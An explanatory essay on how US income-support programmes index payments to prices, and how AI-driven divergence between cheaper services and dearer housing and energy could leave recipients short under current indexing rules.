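# Indexing Income Support When AI Changes Relative Prices

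## What indexing does and how programmes do it now

Governments pay pensions, unemployment benefits and other income support as sums of money, which buy less when prices rise. The usual remedy is indexation (called uprating in Britain), a rule that automatically changes a payment in line with a published statistic. That statistic is usually a consumer price index (CPI), the official measure of the average change in prices paid by consumers. In an ordinary year the choice of index matters little, because most prices rise more or less together. Artificial intelligence could change that by making many goods and services much cheaper while housing, energy and other scarce things become more expensive. The average may then hardly move, and a recipient (a person or household receiving income support) who spends most of a benefit on rent may find that costs have risen while the payment has not.

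A payment has a money value, which is the number of dollars on the cheque, and a purchasing power, which is what those dollars will buy. When prices rise, a fixed payment loses purchasing power faster than people tend to expect. The Congressional Research Service's *Social Security* (2025) gives one American price index as 203.596 in the third quarter of 2007 and 308.729 in the third quarter of 2024. A benefit fixed at $1,000 a month over those seventeen years would have bought, at the end, about what $659 bought at the start. It would have had to rise to $1,516 to keep its purchasing power. Leaving the amount unchanged would therefore have cut the benefit's purchasing power by about a third without a vote in the legislature.

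Social Security, the largest programme in the United States, pays pensions to retired workers and benefits to disabled workers and survivors. For decades, until the 1970s, it had no automatic indexing, and Congress raised benefits by separate acts on no fixed schedule. According to the National Research Council's *Index Design and Index Purpose* (2002), these acts usually more than covered the inflation since the previous increase, so recipients mainly lacked assurance about when the next one would come. In 1969 the Nixon administration proposed to "attach the benefit schedule to the cost of living". Congress agreed in 1972, adding a one-time increase of 20 percent, and the automatic adjustments began in 1975. At first they took effect only when inflation reached 3 percent, a threshold Congress dropped in 1986.

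### From prices to an index

A price index measures how the cost of something changes when prices change, which leaves open, as Grewal, Reddy and Shah, in *The Hidden Politics of 'Affordability'*, put it, "the cost of what exactly?" The simplest answer is a shopping list. A fixed-basket index is the cost of buying the same quantities at new prices, divided by their cost at old prices. Write *q* for the quantity of each good in the basket and *p* for its price, with 0 marking the old period and 1 the new:

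$$I=\frac{\sum_i p_i^1 q_i^0}{\sum_i p_i^0 q_i^0}$$

Statisticians rarely count quantities, and they don't need to. Multiply and divide each term on the top line by the good's old price, and the index becomes

$$I=\sum_i s_i\,\frac{p_i^1}{p_i^0},\qquad s_i=\frac{p_i^0 q_i^0}{\sum_j p_j^0 q_j^0}$$

Here *s* is the good's budget share, the fraction of a household's spending that goes to it. The index is therefore an average of the price ratios, weighted by budget share. A 10 percent price rise adds 4 percentage points to the index if the good takes 40 percent of the budget, but only 0.1 points if it takes 1 percent.

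This example uses two goods and invented numbers large enough to make the effect easy to see. "Services" stands for everything that AI makes cheaper, and "housing" for everything that stays scarce. The average household spends $4,000 a month, $2,400 of it on services and $1,600 on housing, which gives budget shares of 0.6 and 0.4. The price of services then falls by 20 percent and the price of housing rises by 30 percent. The old basket now costs $1,920 plus $2,080, which is still $4,000, so inflation is zero. The budget shares give the same result: 0.6 × 0.8 + 0.4 × 1.3 = 1.00.

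The index is unchanged at 1.00, but the price of housing relative to services has risen by 62.5 percent (1.3 divided by 0.8). The index would also be 1.00 if no price had moved, so the published figure does not distinguish the two cases.

### How the United States adjusts its main programmes

Social Security follows the CPI-W, the consumer price index for urban wage earners and clerical workers. The federal Bureau of Labor Statistics compiles it, weighting each price change by the item's share of these households' spending. To be included, a household must get more than half its income from clerical or hourly-paid work, and at least one member must have worked 37 weeks of the past year. About 30 percent of the population qualifies, according to the Congressional Research Service, and a household living on a pension does not. The reasons for this odd choice of index for a pension are mostly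 historical. The 1972 act referred only to the CPI, and the wage earners' index was the only one at the time. When the Bureau introduced a broader index for all urban consumers, the CPI-U, in 1978, the Social Security Administration kept using the CPI-W.

The agency averages the CPI-W over July, August and September and compares the result with the average for the same quarter of the last year that produced an increase. For the January 2025 adjustment, the average rose from 301.236 to 308.729, an increase of 2.487 percent, which the agency rounded to 2.5. The average retired worker's monthly benefit went from $1,927 to $1,976.

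Social Security benefits rise 3.6 percent for 2027. The Social Security Administration's *Social Security Announces 3.6 Percent Benefit Increase for 2027* (2026) reports that retired workers will receive an average of $75 more a month and that nearly 72 million people receive Social Security. The increase for 2026 was 2.8 percent, and the average over the preceding decade was about 3.1 percent, according to the agency's *Social Security Announces 2.8 Percent Benefit Increase for 2026* (2025).

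Yearly indexing always relies on old prices. Barrett (2026), in *Social Security checks are getting their biggest raise since 2023*, noted that inflation rose again in September 2026, which could soon erode part of the increase. The payment that arrives in December 2027 will still be based on prices from the summer of 2026, about sixteen months earlier. When inflation is steady, recipients can manage because each year's adjustment makes up for the previous year's delay. When one large cost such as rent jumps, they have to cover the increase themselves for a year or more before the formula reflects it.

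Social Security also has a no-cut floor, a rule that the payment never falls in money terms, even when its index does. The CPI-W averaged 215.495 in the third quarter of 2008 and 211.001 a year later, but benefits were not cut. The index recovered to 214.136 in 2010, and benefits still did not change because the comparison was with the 2008 peak. In 2011 the index reached 223.233, and benefits rose by 3.6 percent, the index's increase over that peak. The floor therefore lets benefits buy slightly more while prices are down, until later price rises cancel the gain.

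Several other payments depend on the Social Security adjustment. Supplemental Security Income (SSI), the federal benefit for elderly, blind and disabled people with very little money, rises by the same percentage; about 7.3 million people receive it. Some pensions get only part of the adjustment. One tier of the railroad workers' scheme rises by 32.5 percent of the Social Security figure, and the newer federal employees' pension lags behind it whenever inflation exceeds 2 percent. The ceiling on earnings subject to Social Security tax follows average wages instead, and the Social Security Administration expects it to rise 4.2 percent in 2027, from $184,500 to $192,300. But the law lets that ceiling rise only in a year when benefits do. If falling service prices held the CPI-W flat, the ceiling would not rise either, however fast wages were growing.

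The Supplemental Nutrition Assistance Program (SNAP) gives low-income households money that they can spend only on food. Its maximum benefit, by contrast, depends on the cost of the Thrifty Food Plan, a list of foods that the US Department of Agriculture (USDA) has chosen as a cheap but adequate diet for a couple with two children. Each month USDA (2026) reprices the list by category. It adjusts the cost of eggs by the CPI for eggs, and the cost of dark-green vegetables by a weighted average of the indexes for fresh, frozen and canned vegetables. The total for June 2026 was $1,023.20 a month. USDA's notice to the states, *SNAP* (2026), therefore sets the maximum for a family of four at $1,023 from October 2026. The maximum for a person living alone is 30 percent of that, or $306. The maximum can also fall, and the same notice lowers it in Hawaii, where USDA prices the plan separately.

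With a priced list, unlike a general index, cheaper software cannot pull down the allowance for bread. But somebody has to revise the list as diets and nutritional advice change, and a revision can change benefits by large amounts. A 2018 law required a revision every five years. The Congressional Research Service's *Supplemental Nutrition Assistance Program (SNAP) and Related Nutrition Programs in P.L. 119-21* (2025) recounts that earlier revisions had kept the cost of the plan constant, but the 2021 revision raised benefits by roughly $12 to $16 per person per month.

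Congress closed that route in the budget law of July 2025, *Public Law 119–21* (2025). The department may not revise the list before October 2027, does not have to revise it after that, and may never raise the plan's cost by doing so. The Congressional Budget Office's *Estimated Effects of Public Law 119-21 on Participation and Benefits* (2025) projects an average benefit of $213 a month in 2034, compared with $227 under the old rules. The whole difference comes from revisions in 2027 and 2032 that the office had expected to raise the plan's cost.

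The same law requires the department to adjust the plan's cost each October "to reflect changes in the Consumer Price Index for All Urban Consumers", a rule that may matter more if prices start to diverge. The wording could refer to the food prices inside that index or to the index as a whole. The Congressional Budget Office reads it as a cap, under which the plan's cost may grow no faster than the CPI-U. The department seems to have kept following food prices, since its maximum for October 2026 matches its item-by-item costing to the dollar. If applied, the cap could freeze the food benefit in a year when AI made services cheaper and food became more expensive, which would remove the main advantage of pricing a food plan.

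The earned income tax credit, a payment through the tax system to people in low-paid work, follows a third index, the chained CPI. Its formula allows for consumers switching towards whatever has become relatively cheap. According to Thomson Reuters, the tax authorities adjust indexed tax amounts using the average of this index over the twelve months to the end of August. For 2026 the IRS, the federal tax agency, raised the maximum credit for a family with three or more children by 2.3 percent, from $8,046 to $8,231, while Social Security went up by 2.8 percent. The gap comes partly from the formula and partly from the choice of months, and a family receiving both payments could not have told how much each contributed.

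Temporary Assistance for Needy Families, which provides cash welfare to families with children, has no federal index. Each state sets its own benefit amounts and decides when to raise them. If a state doesn't raise them, they lose purchasing power just as the $1,000 that shrank to $659 did.

### When the average stands still

A recipient in the two-good example lives on $1,000 a month and spends $600 of it on housing and $400 on services, the reverse of the average household's shares of 0.4 and 0.6. After the price changes, the same basket costs $780 plus $320, or $1,100. The recipient's own index is 1.10, but the official index is 1.00, so the adjustment is zero. The Bureau's index is right for the average household, but this recipient is $100 a month short of what the old basket now costs.

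With two goods the size of the error has a simple form. Whatever extra share of the budget a recipient gives to housing must come out of services, so the recipient's index differs from the average one by

$$I_{\text{recipient}}-I_{\text{average}}=(s^{R}_{h}-s^{A}_{h})\left(\frac{p_h^1}{p_h^0}-\frac{p_s^1}{p_s^0}\right)$$

where *h* is housing, *s* as a subscript is services, and *R* and *A* mark the recipient's and the average share. Here that is 0.2 × 0.5, or 10 percentage points. Both factors have to be there. Two households with very different budgets face the same inflation if all prices rise by 3 percent, and if housing rises by 4 percent and services by 2, the error is only 0.4 of a point. This is a large part of why the choice of index has seemed a technical matter. Over the two decades before 2002 the CPI-U outpaced the CPI-W by an average of only 0.13 percent a year, which the National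 Research Council thought too little to justify switching Social Security from one to the other. That judgement came from a period of fairly modest divergence, and the second factor in the formula is the one that AI might enlarge.

Something similar has already happened on a small scale. Social Security benefits did not rise in January 2016, because the CPI-W had fallen from 234.242 to 233.278, and they rose by 0.3 percent in 2017. Premiums for Medicare Part B, the health insurance that many pensioners pay for out of their Social Security cheque, were still rising. A separate "hold-harmless" clause protected most of these pensioners by forbidding a premium increase from reducing their net payment. The clause protects a few percent of enrollees in an ordinary year, but according to the Congressional Research Service it protected about 70 percent in 2016 and 2017. It covers only the premium,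 which the government itself sets and deducts, and Social Security has no similar protection against rent increases.

The no-cut floor also gives the household in the example little protection. If service prices fall by 30 percent instead of 20, the average index drops to 0.94, the floor keeps the payment at $1,000, and the recipient's basket costs $1,060. Under the Social Security rule, the payment then doesn't increase until the average index passes its old peak, which takes a rise of more than 6 percent. Until then, the recipient has to cover any further rent increase from the same $1,000.

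## Working out which prices AI lowers and which it raises

In the two-good example, the error in the payment depends on how much the price of housing rises relative to the price of services. Anyone choosing an index now has to guess how large that gap will become. There are fairly good theoretical reasons to expect it to widen, but the price data for 2026 are less clear. So far AI has visibly raised computer prices, but its effect on service prices is hard to find, and most of the jump in energy prices came from a war.

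### Cheaper services and Baumol's cost disease

A service gets cheaper when AI does part of the work for less than a person would charge. Suppose a bookkeeping firm charges $100 a month, of which $70 pays for staff time. If AI takes over 60 percent of those hours at a tenth of the cost, the firm saves $37.80, and competition could push the price down to about $62. The remaining staff hours, the office and the electricity cost as much as before, so the price can't fall by more than the share of costs that AI replaces. It may fall by less if firms keep some of the saving as profit, which Korinek and Stiglitz (2017), in *Artificial Intelligence and Its Implications for Income Distribution and Unemployment*, attribute to the market power that patents and trade secrets give innovators.

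Work that only people can do tends to become more expensive relative to everything else, even if nothing about the work changes. The economist William Baumol described this in 1967, and it is now called Baumol's cost disease. Suppose a factory worker makes ten shirts an hour, a barber gives two haircuts an hour, and both earn $20 an hour. Ignoring other costs, a shirt costs $2 and a haircut $10. Then better machines double the factory worker's output, and factory wages double to $40. Barbers' pay has to rise to match, or people will stop becoming barbers. A shirt still costs $2, but a haircut now costs $20.

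AI may break this chain by replacing workers instead of raising their pay. Wages would then stay at $20, a shirt would fall to $1 and a haircut would stay at $10. In both cases, a haircut goes from the price of five shirts to the price of ten. But a recipient on a fixed payment can afford half as many haircuts as before if wages double, and just as many if wages stay at $20. So whether the dollar prices of care, teaching and hairdressing rise depends largely on how AI affects wages.

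### The return of scarcity

Korinek and Stiglitz study the case in which machines can do everything workers do. Output *Y* comes from capital *K* and from labour, which is the sum of human labour *H* and machine labour *M*:

$$Y=F(K,\,H+M)$$

The wage equals what one more unit of labour adds to output, written *F* with the subscript *L*. Returns to scale are constant, meaning that doubling every input doubles output, and in that case payments to labour and capital use up the whole of output:

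$$(H+M)F_L+KF_K=F$$

Now add one more unit of machine labour. Differentiating both sides with respect to *M* gives

$$F_L+(H+M)F_{LL}+KF_{KL}=F_L\quad\Rightarrow\quad (H+M)F_{LL}+KF_{KL}=0$$

The first term of the last equation is the loss to existing labour as the wage falls, and the second is the equal gain to owners of capital. The new machine adds its own output and also moves income from labour to capital.

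The fall in wages need not last, because investors respond by building more capital, and if capital grows in step with labour, the wage returns to where it started. The wage does not recover when production also needs something in fixed supply, such as land. Korinek and Stiglitz call this the "return of scarcity". As machine labour multiplies, everyone competes for the same land and natural resources, real wages fall, and the owners of those resources collect all the gains.

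Their housing case is closer to the position of someone on a benefit. Suppose production needs no land and wages still buy as many manufactured goods as before, but people still need land for housing. Wealthy owners take the homes near the city centre, and workers move to the edge, where housing is cheaper and the commute longer. The workers are worse off although no employer has cut their pay. A price index would include the higher rents near the centre but not the extra commuting time.

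Since taxing land doesn't reduce the amount of it, Korinek and Stiglitz argue that a government could tax these gains and leave everyone better off. But their result describes where an economy with unlimited machine labour ends up, and gives no date or rate of increase for rents. It also gives little indication of whether people would spend their savings from cheaper services on housing or on more services.

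### When rent rises and when it doesn't

Song (2026), in *Abundance Is an Expenditure Condition*, works out which of these happens in a small model with three goods. The first, *x*, is automated. The second, *s*, is a fixed-supply good, one whose quantity cannot increase much when its price rises; housing land is the obvious example. The third, *z*, stands for everything else and has a price of one. Making a unit of the automated good uses up 1/*A* units of *z*, where *A* is the productivity of automation, and competition brings its price *q* down to that cost. Each person gets satisfaction

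$$U=v(x)+\beta\log s+\gamma\log z$$

where β and γ measure how much people care about the fixed good and about everything else, and each extra unit of *x* adds less than the one before.

A person who spends sensibly gets the same extra satisfaction from the last dollar spent on each good. With *p* as the rent on a unit of the fixed good, a dollar spent on it adds β/(*ps*), and a dollar spent on everything else adds γ/*z*. Setting these equal gives

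$$ps=\frac{\beta}{\gamma}\,z$$

so everyone spends on the fixed good in the same proportion to *z*. Now add up the whole economy. It has *M* units of *z* in total and uses *qX* of them to make *X* units of the automated good, which leaves *M* − *qX* for people to consume. If the total supply of the fixed good is *S*, then

$$pS=\frac{\beta}{\gamma}\,(M-qX)$$

Only *qX*, total spending on the automated good, can change on the right-hand side. Rent therefore rises only if that spending falls, which a lower price does not guarantee. Suppose *M* is 100, β/γ is one half, and people spend 40 on the automated good, so that total rent is 30. Its price then halves. If people buy the same amount as before, they spend 20 and rent rises to 40. If they buy twice as much, rent stays at 30. If they buy three times as much, they spend 60 and rent falls to 20.

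How much more people buy depends on how quickly they tire of the good, which Song turns into a curvature test. Comparing the last dollar spent on *x* with the last dollar spent on *z* gives

$$\frac{qx}{z}=\frac{x\,v'(x)}{\gamma}$$

and the derivative of the top line on the right is

$$\frac{d}{dx}\bigl[x\,v'(x)\bigr]=v'(x)\,(1-\rho),\qquad \rho=-\frac{x\,v''(x)}{v'(x)}$$

ρ is the relative curvature of *v*. As automation improves, people consume more *x*. In an economy where everyone is alike, spending on *x* then falls and rent rises if ρ is above one. Rent stays the same if ρ is one and falls if ρ is below one. Tax returns probably have a high ρ, because hardly anyone wants a second tax return, however cheap, while personalised entertainment may have a low ρ.

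Song's simulations show the same pattern. As *A* rises from 0.1 to 10,000, rent falls by 3.7 units when ρ is 0.6, stays the same when ρ is 1 and rises by 7.1 units when ρ is 1.8. Song chose the preferences and endowments, and describes the simulations as a check on the theorems, not a calibrated forecast. They don't estimate ρ for any actual AI service.

The equation also depends on assumptions that Song admits are strong. Logarithmic preferences make spending on housing proportional to other spending, but poor households usually spend a larger share on rent than rich ones. And if higher rents lead to more construction, *S* grows and the price rises by less. Even so, the model suggests that a falling share of household spending on AI-exposed services would be better evidence that rents will rise than falling prices for those services, which are only weak evidence.

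### Competing with data centres for electricity

Data centres buy the same electricity as households and can either raise or lower household bills. Their demand raises running costs as operators switch on more expensive power stations, but they also help pay the fixed costs of power stations and lines. Suppose existing customers use 100 units at an average cost of 15 cents, and a data centre adds 10 units. The average falls to about 14.5 cents if the added units cost 10 cents each to supply, and rises to about 15.5 cents if they cost 20.

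Until 2024, data centres seem not to have raised household electricity prices in the United States. In *Have Data Centers Raised Your Electric Bill?*, Watten, Bistline and Blanford (2026) estimate the causal effect of data centres on these prices. A plain comparison of states could mislead, because developers may choose places where they expect power to stay cheap. Watten and colleagues therefore use the length of the interstate highways in the 1947 federal plan as a source of variation in data-centre capacity that should not otherwise affect a state's electricity prices. Fibre-optic cables tend to follow those highways, and data centres follow the cables. After allowing for population and economic output, they find that 10 percent more data-centre capacity lowered average residential prices by about 0.4 percent over 2015 to 2024. For 2019 to 2024 alone, the effect was half as large.

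The direction of this result is more convincing than its size. A highway plan from 1947 doesn't change from year to year, so the method compares states with their neighbours. It also relies on highways affecting power prices only through data centres, which is hard to establish. A simpler comparison of each state with itself over time gives an effect close to zero. Two of the three authors also work at the Electric Power Research Institute, the electricity industry's research body. It seems fairly safe to conclude that data centres did not raise average household prices in those years, but it is less certain that they lowered them.

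The study can't show what will happen next, because it ends before the largest wave of AI investment. It also leaves out any effect through the national price of natural gas, an effect that Watten and colleagues expect was small. They warn that the result could reverse because gas turbine manufacturers have long backlogs, transformers are scarce, and tariffs have made solar panels more expensive. *Data-center growth impacts household electricity costs more through wholesale prices* (Zhou, Xia and colleagues, 2026) models 371 announced projects in Texas that would need 38.9 gigawatts by 2030. In one representative case, household electricity costs rise by 1.64 cents per kilowatt-hour, or $16.40 a month for a home that uses 1,000 kilowatt-hours. About two-thirds of the increase comes from higher wholesale prices and the rest from transmission charges.

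That figure depends a good deal on local rules. The increase shrinks to 0.92 cents if companies can build new gas plants near the data centres, and grows to 1.87 cents if data centres don't share the cost of transmission.

Some large price increases have nothing to do with AI. Average electricity prices in California rose by nearly 40 percent between 2021 and 2024. Watten and colleagues attribute this largely to the cost of wildfires, and the state added few data centres relative to its size. In Virginia, where data centres use more than a fifth of the electricity, prices rose about as much as in the average state.

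### Chips and computers

Memory chips are the clearest case of AI raising a price that households pay. Four large technology companies expected to invest about $720 billion in 2026, mostly in data centres, and chipmakers could not meet the demand. According to ABC News' *Massive AI buildout poses inflation threat as consumers pay more for electricity* (2026), economists at JPMorgan Chase estimate that the prices of some memory chips will rise by as much as 400 percent between 2024 and the end of 2026. Apple raised the prices of laptops and iPads by about 15 to 25 percent, blaming data centres' demand for memory and storage, and Microsoft raised the price of its Xbox console by $100.

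The computer price index in the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Consumer Price Index for All Urban Consumers* (2026) rose 4.6 percent between December 2025 and March 2026, from 33.7 to 35.3. The index was 100 in December 2007, so computers of a given quality still cost about a third of what they did then. Counterpoint Research's *US inflation numbers show impact of memory shortage on PC prices* describes this as the second time in fifteen years that computer prices have risen year on year. The other was at the height of the Covid-19 pandemic.

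Extending this increase over ten years would be a mistake because companies can build more chip factories, though slowly, whereas the supply of land in San Francisco is fixed. Song's model includes a version of this distinction. When computing hardware is an ordinary input and each chip becomes more productive, the extra income from owning hardware eventually disappears, even if the number of chips never grows. The extra income lasts only while a hard limit on total computing capacity keeps demand unsatisfied.

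### Consumer prices in 2026

The Bureau of Labor Statistics did not conduct its October 2025 survey because of the federal government shutdown, so most twelve-month comparisons for October 2026 don't exist. The table below instead compounds the monthly changes from July to October in the Bureau's *Consumer Price Index* (2026).

| Item | Share of the index (%) | Change, July to October 2026 (%) |
|---|---|---|
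| All items | 100 | 1.4 |
| Gasoline | 4.1 | 14.5 |
| Computers and peripherals | 0.32 | 5.8 |
| College tuition and fees | 1.35 | 1.8 |
| Haircuts and other personal care | 0.67 | 1.0 |
| All services except energy | 60.1 | 1.0 |
| Electricity | 2.5 | 0.9 |
| Rent | 7.7 | 0.6 |
| Internet and electronic information services | 0.89 | −2.5 |
| Tax preparation and accounting | not given | −2.8 |
| Software and accessories | 0.03 | −3.3 |

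These figures don't look much like the price divergence that AI might bring, though they cover only three months and some rest on small samples. Rent and electricity both rose more slowly than the average, although from March to October electricity rose by about 2.7 percent, compared with 2.2 percent for all items.

Energy as a whole was much more expensive, mainly because the war between the United States and Iran disrupted oil supplies. Gasoline cost 37.4 percent more in October than a year earlier. In the twelve months to September, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics, energy prices rose by 20.4 percent, food by 2.5 percent and everything else by 2.6 percent, for an overall rate of 3.7 percent. Given its share of the index, energy accounts for roughly 1.3 points of that. The 20.4 percent increase is a very poor measure of AI's demand for electricity.

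AI investment was nevertheless pushing some prices up. *Inflation is still hot, fueled in part by the AI boom* (Horsley, 2026) still named it as a cause of inflation in late November. In July, ABC News reported that many economists expected it to add about half a percentage point to core consumer prices, which exclude food and energy, by the end of the year. That might offset the fading effect of President Trump's tariffs and slower growth in rents. Information technology goods make up less than 1 percent of the core index, so they would have to rise in price by about 50 percent to have that effect alone. The forecast therefore probably depends on higher costs spreading well beyond computers and phones.

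The smartphone index fell 1.7 percent in August but returned to about its July level by October. In August, CBS News' *AI is driving up consumer prices* listed software among the products becoming more expensive because of chip costs, while the Bureau's index for software and accessories fell 2.2 percent that month.

The falls at the bottom of the table don't show that AI lowered prices, though they are about where one would expect it to do so first. Accountants do little tax preparation in the autumn, internet prices can fall for many reasons, and services as a whole kept getting more expensive. The Bureau gives no October figure for legal services, which AI might affect as much as accounting. The index also has no separate category for AI services, and a subscription that does more for the same fee counts as a price fall only if statisticians adjust for quality. Large, measured falls in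 the price of services are therefore still a forecast.

National averages are a poor guide to rents near the AI companies. The Bureau prices about 6,000 homes a month across 75 urban areas, so a sharp increase in a few neighbourhoods of San Francisco would hardly change the national average. Prices of all items in the Pacific states rose 3.5 percent in the year to September, slightly less than in the country as a whole. That is compatible with a large local increase in rents, but isn't evidence of one.

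### What a central bank can and can't correct

The Federal Reserve, the US central bank, aims for average inflation of 2 percent a year. It raises interest rates to slow spending and lowers them to encourage it. *Inflation report finds prices rose faster than expected before midterms* (Cameron, 2026) reports that the bank raised rates in September 2026 and left them unchanged in late October. Interest rates affect some prices sooner than others, and housing is especially sensitive to them, but the bank cannot choose the price of housing relative to services.

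Suppose that in the two-good example, where the average price did not change, the central bank had instead met a target of raising it by 10 percent, with both prices ending 10 percent higher than they otherwise would have been. The price ratios become 0.88 instead of 0.8 for services and 1.43 instead of 1.3 for housing, so housing has still risen by 62.5 percent relative to services. The indexed payment rises from $1,000 to $1,100, but the recipient's old basket now costs $1,210, with $858 for housing and $352 for services. The payment is $110 too small, which is again a tenth of its value, even though the central bank hit its target.

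### A ten-year scenario

Applying every indexing rule to the same set of price changes makes the rules easier to compare. The changes below are assumptions, not forecasts, and are in money terms.

| | Change over ten years | Average change per year |
|---|---|---|
| Rent | +50% | +4.1% |
| Energy | +40% | +3.4% |
| Food | +10% | +1.0% |
| AI-exposed services | −50% | −6.7% |
| Other goods | −10% | −1.0% |
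| Wages | +5% | +0.5% |
| National income per head | +40% | +3.4% |

The fall in service prices is the scenario's boldest assumption. Computers, whose quality improved rapidly, became cheaper by about 5.9 percent a year between 2007 and 2025, and the scenario assumes that a whole group of services will get cheaper slightly faster than that for a decade. It also assumes that rent will rise considerably faster than its annual rate of about 2.4 percent in the autumn of 2026. The energy assumption is less dramatic, as US electricity prices rose by 5.2 percent a year between 2021 and 2024.

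Wages rise far less than national income. If the employment rate stays the same, the wage share of income falls by a quarter, and owners of capital and land receive most of the growth, much as Korinek and Stiglitz would expect. Baumol's cost disease is mild, because a haircut that is almost entirely labour would cost only about 5 percent more.

We can roughly check the rent figure with Song's equation. Suppose the economy's resources *M* grow by 40 percent, like national income, and 30 percent of them went into AI-exposed services at the start. For rent to rise by 50 percent with the supply of housing unchanged, that share has to fall to 25 percent. The share can fall this far even if people buy more of these services, because at half the price they would be buying 2.3 times as many as before.

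The scenario is harder to reconcile with the central bank's inflation target. Inflation of 2 percent a year adds up to about 22 percent over ten years. At the official index's current weights, and applying the rent increase to all housing costs, the increases in rent, energy and food would together add about 22 points. Everything else gets cheaper, so the scenario assumes inflation stays below the target. A reader who thinks the central bank would prevent this can multiply all price, wage and income levels by the same factor, and rent will still have tripled relative to AI-exposed services.

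## Deciding what the payment should hold constant

In the ten-year scenario, AI-exposed services halve in price and rent rises by half. For this example, those are the only changes facing the recipient who spends $600 of a $1,000 payment on housing and $400 on services. How much the payment should change depends on its purpose, which can't be determined from price data. That purpose has to be decided before choosing an index, because an index's accuracy can only be judged against what it is meant to measure.

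### Four aims and what they cost

The simplest aim is to keep the old basket affordable. The same home now costs $900 and the same services cost $200, so the payment has to rise to $1,100. But the average household's index, with weights of 0.4 for housing and 0.6 for services, falls to 0.90. A payment tied to that index would drop to $900, all of which would go to rent. With a no-cut floor, the payment would stay at $1,000.

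A government could instead protect the old standard of living, even if the recipient reaches it with a different basket. Suppose this recipient would be just as content in a home a tenth smaller with 20 percent more services. At the old prices that combination cost $1,020, so the recipient had no reason to choose it. At the new prices it costs $1,050, which is $50 less than the old basket. The recipient can save that $50 only by finding a smaller home and moving, and someone who can't do that still needs $1,100.

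The government could also guarantee certain necessities, such as the recipient's home, and let the recipient manage the rest. If the payment only has to cover the rent, $1,000 is still enough, although the remaining $100 buys half as many services as before. If the government instead raises the $600 meant for housing in line with rents and leaves the other $400 unchanged, the payment becomes $1,300, which covers the rent and buys twice as many services as before. The amount also depends on what the law counts as a necessity. If the list grows to include everything the recipient used to buy, this approach is the same as guaranteeing the old basket.

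Finally, a government may care about the recipient's position relative to other people. The $1,000 payment is a quarter of what the average household spends, and recipients fall behind if everyone else's income grows and theirs doesn't. In the scenario, wages rise by 5 percent and national income per head by 40 percent. The payment must therefore rise to $1,050 to keep pace with workers, or to $1,400 to keep pace with the whole population, including the owners of capital and land.

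| What stays constant | Monthly payment | Services affordable in the old home (before = 100) |
|---|---|---|
| Old basket | $1,100 | 100 |
| Old standard of living, if the recipient can move | $1,050 | 75 |
| Access to the home, if the payment need only cover rent | $1,000 | 50 |
| Access to the home, with the housing part raised separately | $1,300 | 200 |
| Position relative to workers | $1,050 | 75 |
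| Position relative to the whole population | $1,400 | 250 |
| For comparison: average index, no floor | $900 | 0 |

If all prices and incomes had risen by 3 percent, a $1,000 payment would have had to rise to $1,030 whether the aim was to preserve the recipient's old basket of goods, standard of living or relative position. Legislators can leave the aim vague without anyone noticing when all three give the same amount, and in the United States they seem to have done so.

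### The dispute over baskets and living standards

In 1995 the US Senate appointed a commission under the economist Michael Boskin to examine whether the CPI overstated inflation. Alan Greenspan, then chair of the Federal Reserve, had told Congress that the index exaggerated inflation by 0.5 to 1.5 percentage points a year and that a different calculation could save $150 billion over five years. The commission recommended that the Bureau of Labor Statistics stop pricing a basket and try to measure the cost of a constant standard of living. As Grewal and colleagues recount, critics accused the commission of providing a pretext for spending cuts. The National Research Council, which advises the government on scientific questions, then convened a more varied panel of economists and specialists in statistics, psychology and marketing.

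The National Research Council's *Conceptual Foundations for Price and Cost-of-Living Indexes* (2002) describes two approaches, one that holds a standard of living constant and one that holds a basket of goods constant, but its panel could not agree on which to endorse. The standard-of-living approach allows for substitution, in which people buy more of what has become relatively cheap. It also gives statisticians a theory to consult on difficult practical questions, such as how to treat a product that has improved. The sceptics on the panel doubted that any agency could define a constant standard of living while the goods themselves kept changing. A basket is easier to explain, and anyone can see what the statisticians put in it. Marshall Reinsdorf and Jack Triplett, two former researchers at the Bureau, later objected that the basket approach gives no guidance on what belongs in the basket.

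AI strengthens both objections. If recipients replace a tutor and a bookkeeper with one subscription, the old basket contains things they no longer buy. It is also hard to say how much of the subscription would leave them as well off as before.

The panel thought the two concepts were closer in practice than in theory, since statisticians can justify most indexes in use with either one. That seems right when relative prices change slowly. In the example, the payments under the two concepts differ by $50 a month, or by nothing if the recipient can't move.

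Congress's intentions don't resolve the dispute either. According to the National Research Council, the 1972 law required benefits to offset changes in the cost of living, which sounds like the standard-of-living aim. But the law also required the government to use the CPI, which at the time tracked the cost of a basket of goods. Members of Congress appear to have assumed, as most people did, that the CPI measured the cost of living, and the panel found no reason to think they had considered the difference. It concluded that a formula allowing for substitution would best fit the law's wording. It didn't say whether that wording expressed the right goal, which it hadn't been asked to judge.

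The panel rejected some broader versions of the standard-of-living aim. It opposed raising benefits automatically whenever income or payroll taxes rise, because tax changes affect recipients differently and an average adjustment would give some too much and others too little. It also opposed tailoring the adjustment to each person. If the government covered everyone's individual costs, a wine lover would have no reason to switch to something cheaper when the price of expensive bottles rose. Many retirees also have other income, which Congress never meant to protect. The panel thought the simplest solution was to calculate the compensation for someone who lives on the benefit alone.

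### Accuracy and value judgments

The legal scholar Daniel Hemel thinks debates over indexing usually start from the wrong question. His paper *Indexing, Unchained* (2020) discusses the proposal to base Social Security increases on the chained CPI, which tends to rise more slowly than the CPI-W. The Congressional Budget Office estimated in 2018 that the switch would reduce benefits by $134 billion over ten years. Supporters called the chained index more accurate, while AARP, which lobbies for older Americans, called it "even less accurate". Hemel replies that neither side can be right, because inflation depends on what one decides to price, unlike a fixed quantity such as the distance from London to New York.

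He illustrates this with a shopper who buys twelve apples at $0.50 and four bananas at $1, spending $10. When the two prices swap, the shopper buys five apples and ten bananas, again for $10. The old basket now costs $14, so by that measure prices have risen 40 percent. The new basket would have cost $12.50 at the old prices, so by that measure prices have fallen 20 percent. A formula that averages the budget shares from both periods gives a rise of 7 percent. The first two figures are exact for their own baskets, while the third approximates the change in the cost of staying equally satisfied, which nobody can observe directly.

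Hemel argues more broadly that how a benefit should change is a value judgment that depends on why the benefit exists. Social Security is partly a form of compulsory saving, which moves spending from people's working years into old age or disability. An index that keeps recipients' standard of living steady suits that purpose fairly well. But the programme also redistributes income, and SSI does so even more. How much a society should redistribute depends on prices, economic growth and inequality, so Hemel suggests that the formula could include measures of growth and inequality. He argues that people would presumably want to redistribute more if the economy grew a lot and the wealth gap widened while the price level stayed the same. Someone who believes the state owes people only subsistence would disagree, and Hemel accepts that for them the price of a subsistence basket is the right index.

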